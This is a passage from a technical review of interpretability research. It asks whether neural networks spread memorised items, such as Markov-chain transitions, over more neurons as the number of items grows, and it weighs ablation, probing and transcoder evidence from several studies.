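As calculated earlier, averaging unrelated rows can by itself raise the cosine similarity from about 0.55 towards 0.74, the value for a uniform guess. This increase takes more neurons when activity is broad. If activity broadens with N for any reason, the curves will seem to show that more neurons are needed, whatever those neurons store.

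The level of the curve is therefore more informative than its slope. Suppose the most active neuron holds exactly the right row and nine others, equally active, hold unrelated rows. The similarity starts at 1 and falls to about 0.77 by the tenth neuron. If no neuron holds anything relevant, the curve rises to about the same level. Only a curve that rises well above 0.74 shows that the neurons jointly supply information about the target.

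A different problem arises when a neuron's output differs from every row. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between them also contain interference. Some of the connections in those weights do nothing useful and exist only because the features share dimensions.

They illustrated this with the model that compresses and restores its input, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. Ideally each feature would affect only its own output, but the effective weights also connect it to other features' outputs. They classified a weight as useful if removing it raised the loss, and as interference if it didn't. In a second network with different random starting weights, the useful weights were again positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first.

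In a more complex model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so one can't remove the interference simply by discarding small weights. In some fully trained versions, the interference became more regular. Olah and colleagues present all of this as informal work that deserves low confidence.

The problem matters for the test of single neurons at N = 64, where the best-matching neuron output is on average 0.11 nats from the true row. The neuron may store something other than the row, or it may store the row together with errors that other neurons cancel whenever the row is needed. Decoding the neuron alone gives the same distribution in both cases. The ten states easily fit into 64 dimensions, so the readout needn't add interference, but neurons that serve several transitions would.

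### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations differ on how the number of neurons per transition should change with more chains and with a wider layer, and on what should happen after removing the neurons that matter most to a transition. The table assumes a measure that counts real contributions, except in the row on averaging, which is about the curves themselves.

| Explanation | More chains, retrieval only | Wider layer at N = 64 | Removing one transition's top neurons |
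|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition caused by a shortage of neurons | Often rises | Falls | Slight damage to many unrelated transitions |
| Change of algorithm | No change | No change | During inference, equal damage for seen and unseen chains |
| Redundancy | Falls | Rises | Little damage until most copies are gone |
| Composition | Rises to about ten, then levels off | Little change | Damage to transitions with a part in common |
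| Averaging | Rises if activity broadens | Rises if activity broadens | No prediction |
| Accidental sharing | Stays at one | Stays at one | Severe damage to a few unrelated transitions |

**Seen and unseen chains.** The simplest control uses activations from a training chain but takes the row of an unseen chain as the target. If the two curves coincide, averaging explains them. Another control feeds the network sequences from unseen chains. A network that infers should need as many neurons as before, since it treats all chains alike. Park and colleagues compared seen and unseen rows only for single neurons and report neither control for combinations of neurons.

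In the retrieval-only range, the number of transitions rises from 160 at 16 chains to 320 at 32 chains, passing the number of neurons. If a shortage of neurons forces transitions to share them, the number of neurons per transition should change around this point. Park and colleagues trained networks at both sizes, and their curves for increasing N might already show whether it does. Without published counts, we can't tell whether the rise begins there or only where the networks switch to inference.

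**Longer training.** The network with 2,048 chains is below the estimated limit of memorisation, so more training should eventually produce retrieval. Its broad activity should then narrow if it comes from inference, but stay broad if it comes from crowding, because there are 80 transitions for every neuron. Gibson and colleagues trained similar networks for a million steps, about nine times as long as Park and colleagues, but they measured the predictions and the connections between components, not the number of neurons per transition.

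A network with 128 chains would give a cleaner result than one with 2,048. With 2,048 chains, the network would probably memorise only some of them, so the neuron count would mix stored rows with inferred ones. The 128-chain network passes through pair inference and should later memorise nearly all of its chains, with five transitions per neuron.

A layer of 1,024 neurons is wide enough to give each of the 640 transitions in 64 chains its own neuron. Park and colleagues trained such a network, and it never showed pair inference, so a change of algorithm wouldn't confound the comparison. They report which algorithms it used but no reconstruction curves. If the number of neurons per transition fell towards one in this wider layer, that would be good evidence that a shortage of neurons had caused the sharing. If the number stayed the same, superposition would remain possible, since Newgas's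 networks kept their dense circuits even with plenty of neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind on other tasks. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave a small classifier as many dimensions as classes, and its overlapping directions became perpendicular. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several neurons, each with fewer connections, while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. The neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, most of all where each neuron had carried many features. The second method would suit the Markov networks well, because simply widening a layer also gives it more weights to store rows in.

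*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a related treatment for a neuron with two features. The neuron is duplicated, the outgoing weights of both copies are halved, and training continues with a little added noise, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. Nobody seems to have tried this on the Markov networks, where it might distinguish transitions that share neurons by accident from those that share them because the network has too few.

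**Removing neurons.** The most direct test is to remove the neurons that contribute most to one transition and measure the damage to all the others. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from finding a trace of it in the activations to predicting the results of new interventions. The fifth level, the claim that a network uses the feature, requires an intervention of this sort. Park and colleagues report no such intervention on their neurons and leave causal experiments on the attention layers to future work.

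Shilov and colleagues provide a useful example of the procedure. They tested whether removing a group of neurons changes the prediction and whether keeping only that group preserves it. They also checked that the prediction depends on the affected layers, because otherwise any group would appear sufficient. In the "an" example, they kept 10 of the 86,016 neurons in those layers: the six, and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053.

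At N = 64, nine of the other 639 transitions share the chosen transition's chain, 63 share its current state, and 567 share neither. If every transition had a random code of 16 neurons, removing the chosen transition's code would also remove one of the 16 neurons used by a typical unrelated transition. This would slightly damage most of the 567. If the layer instead builds rows from parts that belong to a current state, the damage should fall mainly on the 63 transitions that share the chosen transition's current state.

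Without this division, it would be easy to mistake shared parts for superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in language models, standard measures count a neuron's response to several meanings of the same word as superposition, although part of the overlap comes from the word itself. In the Markov networks, the current state could cause overlap in the same way.

A further check would be to repeat the experiment on a second network, trained on the same chains from different starting weights. Damage from common parts should recur in the same pairs of transitions, while damage from interference should mostly affect different pairs, like the interference weights in the toy model.

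The result may depend on how one removes the neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that setting activations to zero can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same neurons from replacing the activations with values from other inputs. The harm from removing neurons also isn't additive. In the "an" example, removing the six neurons did more harm than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, which gave a median divergence of 3.15. The other neurons apparently push the prediction in the wrong direction once the six are gone.

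*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also finds that different groups of neurons can each be sufficient for the same answer, so a single list of top neurons may miss an equally good alternative. It therefore tests every subset of a chosen group. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets, few enough to test for each of the 640 transitions in a network this small.

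## Is the same pattern found in other networks?

Researchers have found items spread over several neurons in many other networks, including large language models. It is much less clear whether the spread grows with the number of items, because most of these studies keep the task fixed.

### Sixty results from 3,600 pairs

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a network the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to track a changing state. In the main experiment, the states are the 60 elements of the mathematical group A₅, which can be pictured as the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Each input is also one of these rearrangements, and applying it to the current state gives the next one. The network reads a list of inputs and then writes the resulting states in order.

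At every step, the network has to combine an input with the previous state, much as a Markov network combines a chain with the current state. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of input and state but only 60 possible results, and exactly 60 pairs lead to each result. In the Markov mixture, by contrast, every pair of chain and state has its own row.

To find the layers that matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a prompt that leads to a different state. The late MLPs had the largest effect at the position where the network predicts the next state. The last MLP alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit. They then sorted the neurons of the late MLPs by result:

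1. For each of the 60 results, list the 60 pairs that lead to it.
2. Record a neuron's activation for all 3,600 pairs in a 60 × 60 grid.
3. Decode the neuron's output vector into logits, and fill a second grid with the logit it gives to each pair's correct result.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Keep the 60 pairs with the largest products.
6. Compare these pairs with each list from step 1, and assign the neuron to a result if the match is good enough.

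The match is measured with an F1 score, which here equals the share of pairs the two lists have in common, because both lists have 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, or 12 of the 60 pairs. Two random lists have one pair in common on average, which gives a score of 0.017. In the last MLP, 90.0% of the neurons passed the threshold, and 15.5% had a perfect score. In the two layers before it, 79.6% and 38.7% passed.

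### How cleanly the neurons divide

The threshold is easier to pass than the chance figure of 0.017 suggests. Each neuron has 60 lists to match, and the best of 60 random matches scores about 0.07. A more serious problem is that the second grid already contains the right answers. On a clock with three hours, for example, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. If a neuron is equally active for all nine pairs of hours, and its output vector gives logits of 2, 1 and 1 to the results 0, 1 and 2, the three largest products belong to the three pairs that lead to 0. The neuron then gets a perfect score although its activation carries no information.

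Zhang and colleagues also made a measurement that avoids this problem because it ranks neurons by activation alone. They took the most active neurons for each result and checked what fraction of them they had assigned to that result. This precision was 0.797, while neurons picked at random would reach less than 0.08, even if each assigned neuron counted for five results. Neurons that are always active would lower the precision, so most of the strongly active neurons must be selective.

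The recall was only 0.253, so about a quarter of the neurons assigned to a result were among the most active. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different steps of the sequence use different neurons. However, the cut-off explains much of the low recall. Recall divided by precision is about 0.32, which means they selected only about 0.32 times as many active neurons as they had assigned to a result. Even perfect precision would therefore have given a recall of 0.32. GPT-2 small normally has 3,072 neurons per MLP. If the assigned neurons divide evenly among the results, each result has about 46, and they selected the 15 or so most active neurons, of which 12 were correct.

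Two further metrics compare the sets of active neurons, A and B, for two prompts:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Compression is measured on prompts with the same result, and distinction on prompts with different results. If two prompts each activate four neurons and share three, they activate five different neurons in total, so the shared fraction is 3/5. Both metrics averaged close to 1 at every step. They were also high for two other 60-element groups, including addition modulo 60, and for a network the size of GPT-2 large.

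High compression is more informative than high distinction, because it shows that the network treats 60 different pairs almost identically when they lead to the same state. Any code with few active neurons would normally have high distinction. For example, the random code described earlier, with 16 of 256 neurons per transition, uses superposition at N = 64, but its distinction would still be about 0.97.

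The network thus seems to use a distributed code with many neurons for each result. It has about 51 neurons per result, compared with 6.4 per transition in the Markov network with 4 chains, so results don't need to share neurons. The neurons for one result also promote the same state, which suggests a lot of redundancy, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by removing individual neurons.

Because the F1 scores are imperfect, some neurons may be shared between results. Each of a neuron's top 60 pairs leads to exactly one result, so its scores for the 60 results always add up to 1. If a neuron scores 0.2 for one result, 48 of its top pairs lead to other results. It could serve five results equally, or it could respond only to the 12 pairs that share a result, with the other 48 included just to bring the list to 60. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out sharing, because weaker responses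 outside the top 60 don't count. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the scores are high but don't publish their distribution. They found little sign of sharing, but their method could easily have missed it.

### Word pairs in language models

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to find the best-known example in language models of a feature spread over several neurons. They searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that recognise any of 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security". Although many single neurons distinguished an expression from phrases containing only one of its words, they also responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases in a much larger sample of text. No single neuron was reliable, but the summed activations of three neurons in one early layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination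 in the sample.

As with transitions, only one word pair can occur at a time, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes word pairs well suited to superposition. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the first quarter of the layers, as one would expect if neurons there must suppress interference. But unlike the last MLP in the Markov network, those layers come before many others, which can apply a threshold to the sum of the three neurons.

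The same models also had neurons that seemed to represent a single feature. In the smallest model, one responded to French text, and switching it off raised the loss on French by 8% but hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, switching off such a neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove these neurons have no other function, because a rare second feature would be hard to find.

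In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) repeated the word-pair test on newer models with 1,500 common phrases. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. In the first six layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99. The text that activated the best single neuron most strongly almost never contained the target phrase. Information about phrases is therefore easy to read from a few neurons, although hardly any neuron is devoted to one phrase.

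Gemma 4 26B-A4B has more neurons available. Each layer has a shared block of 2,112 neurons and 128 smaller blocks, called experts, of 704 neurons each. The model activates eight experts for each word. Among the expert neurons, the strongest example contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% in the shared block. This difference is consistent with a shortage of neurons forcing phrases to share them. But it could also arise because there are about 43 times as many expert neurons from which to pick the best, or because expert and shared neurons differ in when they are active.

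Good probe scores alone are weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, probes on the neurons of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.827 on average, but probes on a randomly initialised transformer scored 0.798. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) found a similar problem in the residual stream of small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. When the visible symbols were clear evidence of the hidden state, clusters of activations revealed the transition matrix almost as well in an untrained network as in a trained one.

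### How much the most active neurons carry

The answer depends on whether we measure the layer's output or the model's prediction. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the ten most active neurons explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten neurons are about 0.1% of such a layer, so activity is concentrated, but most of the output comes from the other neurons.

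Shabalin and Piotrowski kept between 32 and 128 of the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this made the output worse than a constant guess at the average, probably because a normalisation step after the MLP reacts badly to the missing neurons. They then trained a linear map to correct the reduced output. The model's predictions were now closer to the original ones than with transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active layers that researchers train to imitate an MLP. The reconstruction of the layer's output was still much worse than a transcoder's. (They trained the correction partly on the predictions themselves, which gives it an advantage over transcoders that only learn to reproduce the layer's output.)

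A small set of neurons can therefore retain most of what matters for the prediction while reproducing the layer's output poorly. This is another reason to be cautious about the reconstruction curves of Park and colleagues, who add neurons without any correction.

Transcoders can also help show whether a layer contains more features than neurons, since they can learn many more features than the layer has neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of these learned features are close copies of single neurons. In most of the models they examined, such copies account for around half of all feature activity in late layers and much less in early layers. This fits the earlier finding that superposition is most evident in early layers.

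They also trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights to see which features recur. Two transcoders with a million features each shared about 22,000, close to the 20,480 one gets by counting each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. If the layer stored many more features than that, one might expect more of them to recur. However, two transcoders of a different kind, with only 262,000 features each, shared about 67,000, most of which did not match any neuron. The result depends too much on the method to show how many features the layer holds. Barez and colleagues add that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

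Small groups of neurons can also control a specific step in a model's reasoning. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer. They picked 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The "Texas" group had only two neurons, and suppressing it made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This does not show that the neuron carries the fact alone, since the other neurons with large effects may also be necessary.

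### Squeezing a layer into fewer neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested directly what happens when neurons become scarce. They trained four student MLPs to reproduce the output of a teacher, a 10,240-neuron MLP from the middle of Gemma 3 4B, on web text. The students had the same design as the teacher but ranged from 1,280 to 10,240 neurons. They counted a teacher neuron as matched if some student neuron's input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

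| Student neurons | Teacher neurons with a match |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The number of matches falls much faster than the number of neurons. Yet the narrowest student left only about 15% of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 2% for the widest. Narrow students must therefore approximate much of the teacher's output without copying its neurons, possibly through superposition.

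To look for superposition, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured whether the student's output still shows when a teacher neuron is strongly active. They divided the words of a text into those for which the neuron is among the teacher's 32 most active and all the others. They then measured how far the output points in the neuron's output direction and calculated the separation between the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{top}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma}$$

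Here μ is the average for each group and σ is the standard deviation. They counted a teacher neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70% of the teacher's separation. In the student with 2,560 neurons, 7% of the teacher neurons passed this test without a matching student neuron, and 9% passed with one. (The 9% is higher than the 6.3% in the table because they used a more lenient definition of a match.)

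The two groups together contain about 1,640 teacher neurons, fewer than the student's 2,560 neurons. By this count, the student does not represent more items than it has neurons, so the result does not meet the strict definition of superposition. However, the test may be too strict and miss some of what the student represents.

The test also distinguishes poorly between neurons that the student represents and those it does not, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge. They predicted each teacher neuron's activation from all the student's neurons. The predictions explained 86% of the variance for teacher neurons with a match, 62% for those that passed the test without a match, and 53% for comparable neurons in neither group. Passing the test without a match therefore makes only a small difference.

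In one example, a student passes without storing the teacher neuron's feature separately. Teacher neuron 4300 responds to opening brackets around asides, and no student neuron has similar weights. But a student neuron that responds to dashes produces enough separation by itself, because it tends to be active on the same words. It also pushes the output in the directions of several other teacher neurons that are active in similar contexts. These features occur together, whereas the transitions in a Markov mixture never do, so the example is closer to merging related features than to packing unrelated ones into the same neurons.

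### Numbers built from reusable parts

Arithmetic is a clearer case of composition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes neurons in the first MLP of Llama 3 8B that respond to simple properties of numbers. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. The number 168 has all three properties, so it should activate all three neurons, even though each can be understood on its own.

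*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in a single layer. When the researchers switched off the layer's other neurons, the model still answered 86% of the addition problems correctly, compared with 95% normally. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that switching off just the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. These neurons respond periodically to numbers, with different periods from 2 to 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 3, 13 and 23.

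The model reuses these neurons for calculations with weekdays, months and hours. By the same criterion, weekdays involve 15 neurons, months 16, hours 26 and ordinary addition 28. All but one of the neurons for the first three tasks are among the 28 for addition. The count tends to rise with the range of values, but the larger tasks mostly add neurons to a common set. When only the 28 neurons were active, most errors involved larger numbers, which suggests that the full range requires additional neurons with longer periods. Each count covers a whole task rather than a single sum, and the researchers chose the threshold by eye.

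### Which studies vary the size of the task

Park and colleagues increased the number of items, kept the layer the same, and measured how many neurons each item used. None of the other studies did all three.

| Study | What it varies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Number of chains | Neurons per transition |
| Zhang and colleagues | Group and model size, always with 60 elements | Neurons that match a result |
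| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Kind of calculation | Neurons used for the whole task |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Model size | Neurons needed to detect a feature |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Width of the student | Teacher neurons that the student represents |
| Dugan and colleagues | Number of facts | Smallest layer that works |

Gurnee and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found no single trend. Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models to detect programming languages and facts about people, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and two-word expressions. A larger model has more neurons, so its features should share them less. But it also learns more features, which should increase sharing, and it may divide a broad feature into several narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate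 neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the large model, even though the neurons there are more specialised.

Dugan and colleagues varied the number of items most directly. They gave transformers increasingly large sets of facts, such as who wrote which book, and searched for the narrowest MLP that still let the transformer use at least 99% of them. When they replaced a transformer's MLP with one that stored different authors for the books, the loss on all the other words rose by only about 3%, which shows that the facts were largely confined to the MLP. Repeating the experiment with a fixed width, and counting the neurons behind each fact as the set grows, would come much closer to testing the pattern in the Markov networks.
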